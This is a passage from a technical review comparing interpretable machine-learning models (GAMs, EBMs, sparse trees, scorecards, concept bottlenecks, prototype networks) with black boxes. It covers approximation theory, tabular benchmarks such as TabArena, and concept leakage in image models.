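A person could also follow the layered version if its intermediate numbers meant something. In a lending model, one might be the ratio of debt to income and another a summary of late payments. Standard training doesn't require a network's intermediate numbers to have such meanings. When they don't, composition makes the network more accurate but harder to read. A model with named intermediate steps might be both accurate and readable.

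### Additive targets

Some targets avoid the curse because each feature contributes separately. In the 1980s the statistician Charles Stone worked out how quickly the average squared error can fall as the number of cases n grows. For a general function of d features, the best achievable rate is n^(−2p/(2p+d)), where p measures smoothness. With p = 1, the function's slope is bounded, and with p = 2, the slope changes gradually. If the function is a sum of one curve per feature, the rate is n^(−2p/(2p+1)), which doesn't depend on d. The table gives the factor by which the number of cases must grow to halve the squared error.

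| Features | General, p = 1 | Additive, p = 1 | General, p = 2 | Additive, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 64 | 2.8 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2,048 | 2.8 | 64 | 2.4 |

An additive target therefore suits a GAM very well, but not every transparent model. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, studied targets that are the sum of s smooth curves, each depending on one of d features. For p = 1, the best possible error is about s/n^(2/3) or s × log(d/s)/n, whichever is larger. With 10,000 cases and ten relevant features, the first quantity is about 0.02. The second stays below that even with a million columns, so irrelevant features do little harm. A decision tree that predicts the average outcome in each leaf can do no better than about n^(−2/(s+2)), or 0.2 here, ignoring constants, even if it splits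 the data in the best possible way. This is because each leaf uses only its own cases, so the tree has to relearn the effect of a feature such as age in each part of the data.

If the target is not additive, a GAM still converges quickly, but only to the best additive approximation. More data cannot remove the remaining error, and on parity the GAM does no better than guessing.

### What a shallow tree can approximate

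Trees can also use richer tests than "feature 7 exceeds 0.4". Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, fixed a target classifier, which could be a neural network, and a family of simple yes-or-no tests. They then asked how deep a tree of these tests must be to agree with the target on all but a share ε of cases. They proved that exactly one of the following is true:

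- For some distribution of cases, no tree of these tests gets arbitrarily close to the target.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no function of ε alone limits the depth they need.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every ε above zero.

The result rules out intermediate cases, such as a target whose trees must grow deeper as the permitted error shrinks. It assumes that the family of tests has finite VC dimension, which limits how many points the tests can label in every possible way. For richer families, Bressan and colleagues prove that a depth proportional to log(1/ε) is enough in the third case, but leave open whether a fixed depth is enough.

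The proof of the third case combines weak trees into a strong one. Suppose that for every distribution, some tree of depth t beats guessing by a fixed amount. Then a majority vote of r such trees can correctly classify every case in any finite sample, where r doesn't depend on the sample's size. A single tree of depth r × t can reproduce the vote by running the r trees in sequence.

Their main example is deciding whether a point lies inside a ball of radius 1. No tree can do this if every test looks at the same single coordinate, because it cannot tell apart points that differ only in the other coordinates. If each test instead compares a weighted sum of all the coordinates with a threshold, it makes a flat cut through space, and a tree can combine these cuts to approximate the ball as closely as desired. But the tree can be expected to grow without limit as the data concentrate near the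 ball's surface. This changes if there is a margin, meaning that no point lies at a distance between 1 and 1 + μ from the centre. The surface of a solid with flat faces then fits inside this gap, and a tree can check the faces one by one, so the tree's depth depends only on μ and the number of dimensions.

A fixed depth can still be enormous. With μ = 0.1, an eight-sided shape is enough in two dimensions, but in 20 dimensions the solid needs at least 33 million faces. This bound comes from comparing the area of the outer sphere with that of the tiny cap each face can cut off. Parity on 30 bits also belongs to the third case, because a tree with 30 levels computes it exactly, but that tree has over a billion leaves. Bressan and colleagues call all these targets "interpretable", by which they mean only that the depth has a limit. They do not consider how long finding the trees would take.

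### Limits based on the shortest program

Rao measures a function's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, which avoids having to choose a language such as trees. An explanation shorter than the shortest program for a model must disagree with the model on some input. This restates Rudin's point about perfect explanations in terms of program length.

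Rao then concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error together. The theorem is too weak to support this conclusion, because it guarantees only one disagreement, and an explanation that fails on one input in a billion may well have negligible error. A short program also isn't always readable, since a few lines of code can generate numbers that look random to anyone who reads them.

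Two other results from Rao have gaps in their proofs. Rao states that for a random yes-or-no function of n bits, any program shorter than about 2^n − n bits must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. The proof works only for programs up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits long. That still rules out short explanations of random functions, though a task with learnable patterns isn't random. Rao also claims that explaining a model near a single input takes only about log(Lr/δ) bits, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood. This is reasonable if the neighbourhood is so small that one value fits all of it. In a larger neighbourhood, the explanation needs different values for different parts, and the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store them.

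These limits concern how closely a simple explanation can copy an existing black box. A transparent model trained directly on data has to predict outcomes, so it can disagree with the black box on many cases without being less accurate. If the outcomes are noisy, as in the argument from Rashomon sets, some of the black box's extra detail may not be worth copying.

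## Benchmark comparisons on tables of data

In theory, the accuracy gap between transparent and black-box models should be small on noisy tables and larger where features interact in complicated ways. Most real tables have some noise and some complicated interactions. Researchers measure the gap in practice with benchmarks, training many kinds of model on the same collection of tables. Its size depends on which transparent models they include. Breiman included only CART trees, and several newer transparent methods are more accurate.

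### How programs fit transparent models

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that a program builds from thousands of tiny decision trees. Suppose a lender wants to predict default from debt ratio, late payments and age of accounts. The program starts by giving every past applicant the same score. It then fits a tree with two or three leaves to the remaining errors, using only debt ratio, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output, perhaps 1%, to the scores. Next it does the same with late payments alone, then age of accounts alone, and then returns to debt ratio.

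After many rounds, the program adds up all the trees that used debt ratio. Since these trees depend only on debt ratio, their sum is a single stepped curve that anyone can plot, and the program no longer needs the trees. Small updates matter when features overlap, because if the program fitted debt ratio completely before moving on, the curve for debt ratio would absorb effects that debt ratio shares with late payments.

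The program can then add a few two-feature terms. It holds the curves fixed and, for each pair of features, splits each feature's range at one point, dividing the applicants into four groups. If the average remaining error differs a lot between the groups, the pair probably interacts. The program keeps the best few pairs and fits a surface to each in the same small steps.

Here is how such a model might score one applicant, with invented numbers:

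| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.0 |
| Debt ratio | 45% | +0.6 |
| Late payments | 2 | +0.9 |
| Age of accounts | 12 years | −0.4 |
| Debt ratio with late payments | 45% and 2 | +0.2 |
| Total | | −0.7 |

The total is the log-odds of default, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts to a probability, here 33%. If the applicant had no late payments, the late-payment curve might contribute −0.3 and the pair term nothing, which would make the total −2.1 and the probability 11%. A loan officer can work this out with the plots and a calculator.

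Some GAMs use a small neural network for each curve instead of trees. *GAMI-Net* (2020) introduced one and found it about as accurate as the EBM on 20 tables with numerical outcomes. Networks tend to be more accurate when the true curves are smooth, and EBMs when the curves have steps.

Programs for optimal sparse trees, such as GOSDT, minimise the error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf. Unlike CART, they prove that no other tree within their limits scores better, using branch and bound to rule out large groups of trees without building them. With 1,000 cases and λ = 0.01, each leaf adds as much to the score as ten errors. If the best tree so far has five leaves and 100 errors, its score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If three particular leaves already make 130 errors, and any tree containing them needs at least one more leaf, every such tree scores at least 0.13 + 0.04 = 0.17, so the program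 can discard them all. It also never needs to split a leaf with ten errors or fewer, because the extra leaf would add at least as much to the score as the split could remove.

Zhang's Duke University dissertation, *Sparse and Accurate Models Towards Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), extends provably optimal trees to numerical outcomes and survival times. Zhang reports that sparse models of this kind can match black boxes.

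A scorecard is a sum of whole-number points. It might add two points for two or more late payments and one for a debt ratio above 40%, subtract one for accounts older than ten years, and list the risk for each total in a table. The easy way to make one is to fit a logistic regression and round the weights, but rounding can make the model much worse. Ten features with weights of 0.4 would all round to zero, although together they can change the log-odds by 4. Newer programs therefore search over whole numbers directly, with a penalty for each feature used, and branch and bound helps with this search too.

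Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. A program such as PySR starts with a population of random formulas and changes them repeatedly, for instance by replacing addition with multiplication or by inserting part of one formula into another. It keeps the ones that fit well for their length. It ends with the best formula it found of each length, then uses a selection rule to pick one that balances accuracy against simplicity.

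### Which transparent models do best

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 transparent methods on 216 real tables, 137 with numerical outcomes (regression) and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes (classification). On the regression tables, EBMs had the best average rank. The next group was symbolic regression, IGANN (a neural-network GAM) and polynomial regression with LASSO (a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which can set some to zero). Single trees, nearest neighbours and linear models came last. In a comparison of scores instead of ranks, the difference between EBMs and symbolic regression was not statistically significant.

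In a harder test, they trained each model on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested it on the remaining quarter. EBMs, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while trees and polynomial regression ranked lower than before.

The classification tables produced no such order. EBMs had a slight lead, naive Bayes (which treats the features as independent within each class) did badly, and the other methods' results overlapped. Properties of the table, such as its size and how cleanly a single feature separates the classes, predicted the difference between two methods for most pairs in regression but almost none in classification. Someone with a classification problem therefore has to try several methods.

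GOSDT and ordinary greedy trees were about equally accurate on these tables, with the greedy trees slightly ahead. GOSDT's trees had far fewer nodes but took about 100 times as long to find. The similar accuracy fits the finding by Harviainen and colleagues that changing a single test in a greedy tree usually helps little.

On tables with more columns, EBMs, IGANN, trees and polynomial regression had lower regression scores, and nearest neighbours had much lower ones. Linear models and symbolic regression held up fairly well. For symbolic regression, this is partly because PySR first selected at most 12 features and searched for formulas only over those. It did relatively worse on tables with many rows. Tripling its running time on ten large tables made almost no difference, and the authors suspect that the rule for choosing a formula picks short ones even when there is enough data to support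 longer ones.

On regression tables, the methods' average performance depended much less on the number of columns than on whether one feature was strongly correlated with the outcome, whether similar cases had similar outcomes, and whether the relationship was close to linear.

These results help someone choose among transparent models, but the study has no black-box baseline, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using them. It also kept the models small, limiting EBMs to two pair terms and ordinary trees to six levels.

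### How far behind the black boxes they are

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables. They used 68,500 model runs to search for good settings and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. Black boxes could still perform better on average, because a GAM needs to match them only on some tables to refute a strict trade-off.

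*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls the EBM consistently competitive with XGBoost and random forests. It relies on a comparison across several widely used data sets, published in the documentation of InterpretML, the toolkit that implements the EBM.

A larger test by people who were not promoting GAMs gave less favourable results. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, tables with quality problems and tables that did not come from a real prediction task. They tried up to 201 settings for each model, then combined the best into a weighted average, called an ensemble. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search.

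The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A model gains points by having a lower error than another model on a table, and a lead of 400 points means it should win ten times for every loss. A random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000 points. The last column below shows how much lower the best model's error was, as a percentage of the listed model's error, averaged over all tables.

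| Model (tuned and ensembled) | Type | Elo | Distance from best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,569 | 6.4 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1,552 | 6.7 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,532 | 8.3 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,489 | 7.6 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,446 | 9.1 |
| EBM | GAM with pair terms | 1,292 | 14.4 |
| Random forest | Many trees voting | 1,201 | 14.9 |

The EBM ranked above the random forest, the black box that Breiman graded A+ for prediction, but clearly below the newer black boxes. Its rating implies that LightGBM would beat it on about 80% of tables and RealMLP would beat it on about 83%.

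The margins are much smaller than those percentages make them look. For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena measures error as one minus the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. If the best model on a table has an AUC of 0.900, a model at LightGBM's average distance from the best would have 0.891, and one at the EBM's would have 0.883.

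The EBM in the table is also harder to read than a single EBM. Averaging the scores of several GAMs gives another GAM with averaged curves, but the pair terms accumulate if the models include different pairs. If the ensemble averages probabilities instead, the result isn't exactly additive. When the EBM was tuned but models with different settings weren't combined, its rating fell to 1,236, and that version still averages models trained on different parts of the data.

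Since then the competition has become stronger, mainly because of tabular foundation models, large neural networks that developers train once, often on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table in which some outcomes are known, the network predicts the rest in a single pass, without further training. In 2025 Erickson and colleagues found that one of these models, TabPFNv2, led on the 33 tables small enough for it to handle.

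By October 2026, newer models had moved well ahead of older ones. In *Tabular Models Benchmark*, Kalelioğlu tested 13 models on 19 tables. The foundation model LimiX-2 received an Elo rating of 1,503, compared with 673 for LightGBM and 554 for logistic regression, the only transparent model in the test. XGBoost came last with 527, although it had done well on TabArena, so the order of the older models depends a good deal on the choice of tables and settings.

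Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, an undated page that reproduces a later version of the TabArena leaderboard, lists the EBM 16th, about 160 Elo points behind LightGBM. The gap was 240 points in 2025, but Elo ratings depend on which other models are in the pool, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the EBM is catching up.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give some idea of where the remaining gap comes from. On eight tables with yes-or-no outcomes and 5 to 57 features, four kinds of black box had an average AUC of 0.917. A GAM with smooth curves and no pair terms reached 0.900, and a linear model 0.883. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore closed half of the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the other half to interactions, so an EBM with pair terms might recover some of it.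 The gap may be wider in practice, because an analyst would deploy the best of the four black boxes.

Their main experiment also bears on post-hoc explanations. SHAP is a popular method that divides each prediction of a black box among the features. Selbæk and Hammer turned its output into one curve per feature and used the sum of the curves to predict outcomes. These predictions had an AUC of 0.895, slightly below that of the GAM they had fitted directly to the data. So a bank that explains its black box to customers with one curve per feature could instead use a GAM, which would predict at least as well as those curves. The bank would lose only the black box's interactions between features, which the curves already omit.

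### Trees that pass on the hard cases

If a simple model does well on most cases, it may be enough to use a black box only for the rest. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of small trees that handle most cases and defer the others to a black box. The table shows accuracy on six of the paper's data sets, with the trees deferring at most a quarter of cases to XGBoost.

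| Data set | Single tree (%) | Defer trees (%) | XGBoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aging | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Home-equity credit | 70.5 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Bike | 93.5 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| Spambase | 92.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| Wine | 83.4 | 87.9 | 88.6 |
| Rl | 76.1 | 79.7 | 82.8 |

The single tree came within two percentage points of XGBoost on 11 of the 17 data sets for which the paper lists accuracies. The paper, whose authors include Rudin, acknowledges that a gap remains on data that are not noisy. On the Rl data set, the single tree was 6.7 points behind.

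Each leaf of a defer tree predicts "yes", predicts "no" or passes the case to the black box. The program looks for the tree with the lowest total penalty, counting 1 for each error, a smaller amount η for each case passed on, and a further amount for each split. Suppose 100 past cases fall into a leaf. Predicting "yes" for all of them would make 20 errors, and the black box would make five. If η is 0.1, passing them on adds 5 + 10 = 15 to the total, which is less than 20, so the leaf defers. If η is 0.2, passing them on adds 5 + 20 = 25, so the leaf predicts "yes".

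Cases that the first tree defers go to a second tree, which can also predict or defer, and the black box handles only the cases that the last tree defers. Adding a second tree can take fewer splits than enlarging the first, where every deferring leaf would need its own extra branches. The second tree takes the cases from all of those leaves together, so one new split can serve them all. In the paper's example for the Bike data, two trees have 13 leaves in total, three of which send cases to XGBoost.

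Unlike CART, the program evaluates each possible first test by quickly completing the rest of the tree with greedy choices and measuring the result. It keeps the test whose completed tree was best, then repeats the process one level down. This can find an XOR pattern that CART would miss, because the completed tree can use both features before the program scores the first test.

Heile and colleagues found a problem with this approach. A black box appears most accurate on training cases where it has memorised noise, so a simple tree tends to defer those cases to it. On new data, the black box's error on deferred cases could be more than ten times the simple tree's error on the cases it kept. They therefore retrain the black box after each stage on all the data, with less weight on cases further from the deferred region, which emphasises the hard cases without training on them alone.

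The method had to defer about 40% of cases to come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 data sets. Other hybrid methods had to defer more than half. Deferring 40% still leaves many people with an opaque decision, probably including many borderline applicants, who may have the strongest reasons to ask for an explanation. An organisation can instead use an EBM as the final model, which makes every decision readable but may lose some accuracy.

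### Foundation models as weighted neighbours

Another kind of hybrid keeps the foundation model but changes its last step. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, started with a foundation model called TabICL. It converts each row of a table into 512 numbers, known as an embedding, and a small neural network then turns the embedding into a prediction. They replaced that small network with a weighted average of known outcomes:

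prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is the outcome of a past case, recorded as 0 or 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the main version, the weight of a past case is proportional to e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between its embedding and that of the new case, and γ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. If three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third had diabetes, the predicted risk is 0.7, and a doctor could look up all three patients.

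This version, KernelICL-Gaussian, averaged 82.87% accuracy on 55 tables with yes-or-no outcomes. The original TabICL scored 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged 32 predictions per case, and XGBoost with default settings scored 80.99%. The difference between KernelICL and TabICL was not statistically significant.

The average usually involves far more than three patients, though. To count them, Miftachov and colleagues use the perplexity of the weights, e^(−Σ w log w), which equals 5 when five cases have equal weight and all others have none. The typical perplexity was about 29% of the training rows. With 1,000 past patients, that would be like averaging 290 of them, too many records for a doctor to read to check one prediction.

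If the user restricts the average to the five nearest cases, accuracy drops to 81.28%, about 1.5 points below the version that chooses the best number of neighbours for each table. That is still slightly better than XGBoost with default settings, and a person can reasonably read five records.

The doctor cannot see why those five patients count as similar, because the embeddings come from a large neural network. The applicant facing a nearest-neighbour model with a thousand features had the same problem. Results from a diabetes data set offer some reassurance. Using five neighbours, KernelICL classified 116 of 154 test patients correctly, compared with 106 for an ordinary nearest-neighbour model. Its neighbours also resembled the new patient more closely in glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. But this is a post-hoc check on the embedding, averaged over patients, and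 does not explain individual predictions.

### Tables with hundreds or thousands of columns

Few of these comparisons involve wide tables. *Position* (2026) counts 51 tables in TabArena, of which 30 have yes-or-no outcomes, eight have more than two classes and 13 have numerical outcomes. Of the 38 classification tables, 36 fit within TabICL's limits of 500 features and 100,000 training rows, so at most two have more than 500 features. In the KernelICL study, one table has 970 columns, which come from an image in a handwriting-recognition task, and the other 54 have at most 95. The tables in the *GAMI-Net* comparison have between 3 and 266 variables.

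TabBench V2, a benchmark from the French company NeuralkAI, has 189 classification tasks with 2 to 1,777 features. According to the newsletter article *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the latest foundation models have a win rate of about 83% on these tasks. The comparison is with boosted trees and tuned neural networks, so the result does not measure any loss of accuracy from using a transparent model.

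Gene-expression data are wider still. A study may measure 20,000 genes in a few hundred patients. That is over ten times as many columns as the widest table in TabBench V2, and too few rows for TabArena, which excludes tables with fewer than 500 training rows. The benchmarks therefore don't show which kind of model such data would favour, and the answer isn't obvious. An EBM would have about 200 million pairs of genes to consider, and with so few patients many pairs would look important by chance. But a black box would have just as few patients to learn from, and if a handful of genes provide most of the predictive information, a sparse linear model may do just as well.

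### What the averages hide

A small gap in accuracy can mean a much higher number of errors. On a data set called Pol, Heile and colleagues' single tree was 97.2% accurate and XGBoost was 98.5% accurate. The gap is little more than one point, but the tree made almost 1.8 times as many mistakes. On the home-equity data, a gap of 0.6 points meant only about 2% more mistakes. Both gaps count as ties under a rule that treats any difference within two points as a tie.

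The average gap between models also shrinks when a collection contains tables on which no model can do well. Nine of the 55 tables in the KernelICL study are forecasts of exchange rates, which are hard to predict. If every model does about equally badly on those nine, the average gap on the other 46 is about 20% larger than the overall average. Two more of the 55 are bankruptcy tables with the same numbers of rows and columns, so one data set may count twice. All 55 come from a collection of 300 called TALENT, and only 39 of those 300 met the criteria that Erickson and colleagues set for TabArena.

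Elo ratings also record only which model won, not by how much, and TabArena's overall rating combines tables with different kinds of outcome and different measures of error. *Position* scores the three kinds of outcome separately for its own analysis. TabArena includes only tables that analysts can reasonably split at random into training and test rows, which rules out making predictions about future customers from data on past ones. TabArena's maintainers have since released a second collection, BeyondArena, and a paper on how well foundation models perform outside those conditions.

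Most leaderboards have no column for readability. An EBM with ten curves and one with 300 curves and 50 surfaces are both listed as "EBM", though a loan officer could use only the first. Scorecards, perhaps the easiest models to use by hand, are not in TabArena's original line-up or among the 16 methods in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*.

Benchmarks also use each table as supplied, which Erickson and colleagues list as a limitation because better features could raise accuracy and change the ranking. This matters particularly for Rudin's argument that readable models help people find and fix faults in the data. Nobody examines the model between training and testing in a benchmark, so the scores cannot reflect that advantage, if it exists.

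## Experiments on images

A weighted sum of pixel values is inaccurate as well as unreadable. For example, a positive weight on red at one position in a photograph helps identify a red bird only when the bird is at that position. Researchers who want readable image models therefore usually use a neural network to turn the pixels into concepts and a simple formula to turn the concepts into a prediction. Experiments can measure how much accuracy this approach loses, but they also have to establish whether the concepts match their names.

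### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design for modern networks. A network g takes an image x and outputs a score for each concept, and a second model f predicts the label y from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Each training image comes with its correct label and a list of the concepts it contains. The concept loss measures how far the scores are from that list, and the task loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. Koh and colleagues used these losses in three ways:

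- Independent training fits g to the listed concepts and f to the true concepts, separately.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. A small λ lets the scores drift from the listed concepts if that helps predict the label.

Their main test used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The model f was linear, with one weight for each pair of concept and species. Here is how such a model might compare two species, with invented numbers:

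| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for scarlet tanager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | +2 | +2 |
| Crest | 0.1 | +3 | −2 |
| Black wings | 0.5 | −2 | +4 |

The cardinal's total is 1.8 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 1.1 and the tanager's is 1.8 − 0.2 + 2.0 = 3.6, so the model predicts a tanager. A birdwatcher who sees that the wings are red but in shadow can set the score for black wings to 0. The totals become 2.1 for the cardinal and 1.6 for the tanager, so the prediction changes to cardinal. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones from the data, and accuracy rose substantially.

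Without corrections, the black box was wrong on 17.5% of test bird photographs, the joint bottleneck on 19.9%, and the independent and sequential bottlenecks on about 24%. On knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from ten concepts, the joint and sequential bottlenecks were slightly more accurate than the black box. Radiologists use those concepts to assign the grade, so the list contains most of what a model needs, whereas the 112 bird attributes do not define the 200 species.

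### Prototype networks

A prototype network needs no list of concepts. It compares parts of a new photograph with parts of photographs it has stored. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known version, ProtoPNet. Rudin was one of the authors. It classifies a bird as follows:

1. A neural network converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, with between 128 and 512 numbers for each cell.
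2. For each stored prototype, which is a list of the same length, the program computes the squared distance d² to all 49 cells.
3. It converts each distance to a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, and keeps the highest of the 49.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each species.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so a user can look at the prototype. For one red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 to a stored head and 4.4 to a stored wing. With a weight of 1 each, these similarities add 10.9 to that species' total.

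ProtoPNet started with ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. Chen and colleagues built it on six networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. On cropped bird photographs, the prototype versions ranged from 3.5 percentage points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate. The best prototype version reached 80.2% and the best black box 82.3%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black box of the time. However, that black box was a single model, and combining three ProtoPNets gave the user up to 6,000 prototypes to consider. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three reached 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best competing result in the paper.

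*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and others, describes ProtoPNet's accuracy as comparable to black boxes', which is fair for the single networks. But *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that ProtoPNet's published code let accuracy on the test photographs influence training, which may have inflated its scores. The same paper lists 86.1% accuracy on the bird data for ST-ProtoPNet, a later prototype network.

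A prototype also doesn't tell the user which features make two image parts match. Two wings may be similar in colour, pattern or outline, but the distance between them combines hundreds of unnamed numbers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method to explain the prototypes, which means relying on a post-hoc explanation again.

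### Recent accuracy on birds and ImageNet

Hand-made concept lists take a lot of work to make, and they may leave out things the network uses. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) instead took the concepts from a trained black box. Their method, M-CBM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the black box's internal numbers as a longer list in which few entries are active at once. A language model, GPT-4.1, names each entry based on the images that activate it most strongly, then marks whether the concept is present in each of about 1,000 images. The researchers train a concept layer on these marks and a linear model on the concept scores.

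The table compares this method and the 2020 bottlenecks with black boxes built on the same kind of network. The M-CBM results are for the strictest setting, in which about five concepts account for at least 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. ImageNet contains about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Model | Images | Concepts | Accuracy (%) | Black box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
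| Koh and colleagues, independent | Birds | 112 | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| Koh and colleagues, joint | Birds | 112 | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Birds | 278 | 73.7 | 76.7 |
| De Santis and colleagues | Skin lesions | 73 | 72.8 | 79.4 |
| De Santis and colleagues | ImageNet | 2,648 | 72.2 | 76.2 |

The four-point gap on ImageNet means about 17% more mistakes. M-CBM's accuracy on ImageNet is higher, at 73.6%, when averaged over settings that allow between 5 and 30 contributing concepts. The black boxes use designs from the mid-2010s (Inception-v3 for Koh and colleagues, ResNets for De Santis and colleagues), so the table shows how much accuracy is lost by adding a bottleneck to an older network, not how far the bottleneck models trail today's best image models. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (November 2026) reported results with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network.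 One bottleneck reached 69.8% on ImageNet, and another, with 112 concepts, reached 77.7% on the birds.

*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of unnamed concepts and adds them to a model one at a time, choosing the concept that best accounts for the model's current disagreements with a black box. The paper reports accuracy close to the black box's, and sometimes above it, with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that also work without hand labels. With only a few dozen concepts, a person can check each name. But the image tests had between 7 and 102 classes and included neither the bird data nor the full ImageNet.

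### How meaningless concepts can match a black box

High accuracy does not show that a bottleneck uses its concepts as named. Suppose a network summarises each photograph in two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the black box scores a species by 3z₁ + z₂. Someone now invents two concepts at random:

"curved beak" = z₁ + 2z₂

"red wing" = 2z₁ − z₂

Adding them gives 3z₁ + z₂, exactly the black box's score. A linear model over these concepts would match the black box perfectly, but its explanation ("curved beak and red wing, equally weighted") would be nonsense.

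Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, bounded the error in copying any linear classifier with random concepts. Let d be the number of values in the network's summary and k the number of random concepts, each a random weighted sum of those values. The expected squared error is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, and it is zero once k reaches d. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that fewer than d concepts can suffice. If the summaries of real images lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m random concepts are enough to recover them exactly, even when m is much smaller than d.

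This is an extreme form of concept leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the named concept and the label predictor uses it. Leakage helps explain why accuracy often rises with the number of concepts. M-CBM has 2,648 concepts on ImageNet, more than the 2,048 values in its ResNet50's summary. Its concepts are not random and its last layer is sparse, so the theorem does not show that it leaks. But nearly matching the black box's accuracy with that many concepts is weak evidence that the concepts are named correctly.

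### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues tested how much the bird concepts can explain. They gave classifiers only the concepts that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas widely used bottlenecks exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, with one worker per photograph, and a network may detect gradations that a yes-or-no answer omits. A model that relies only on the concepts could therefore exceed 37.5%, but the gap still needs an explanation.

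The training labels are part of the explanation. To smooth out annotation errors, Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concepts. If most crows were annotated as having black wings, all crows were labelled that way. These labels agree with the per-photograph annotations on only about 82% of the entries, yet bottlenecks match the labels on about 95%. A photograph might show only a bird's head while its label includes the colour of the legs. A network can match that label only by recognising the species from the head and inferring the leg colour from the species, although it was meant to infer the species from the concepts.

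Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the photograph each concept score could depend on, and trained a linear model to predict the species from the scores:

| Region available to each score | Match with concept labels (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 95.8 | 72 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 43 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 16 |

With 33-pixel patches, species accuracy fell by 29 points, while the match with the concept labels fell by only about five. Some loss of accuracy is expected because a small patch can't contain a whole wing pattern, and according to the paper, changing the network may alter more than the region's size. Still, much of the information about species apparently came from outside the part that each concept describes.

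Signs of this problem had appeared earlier, when *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) applied saliency methods to the same 112 concepts. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the maps for wing pattern or leg colour covered the whole bird in some of the paper's examples.

Leakage also undermines corrections by users. If the score for "curved beak" really tracks the species, the label predictor has learned to use it as evidence of species. A birdwatcher who changes the score after looking at the beak is supplying a number with a different meaning. Koh and colleagues saw this in a knee X-ray model trained with little weight on the concept loss. Replacing its scores with the true concept values made its predictions slightly worse.

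### Side channels

Some designs let information bypass the concepts through an explicit side channel, an extra set of unnamed numbers that passes from the image to the label predictor alongside the concept scores. The side channel can supply information missing from the concept list, but the predictor may then ignore the concepts. A popular design, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. Saralajew and colleagues found that one such model identified 76.9% of the birds, while a linear model given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. When they trained the concept embedding model on per-photograph annotations, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%.

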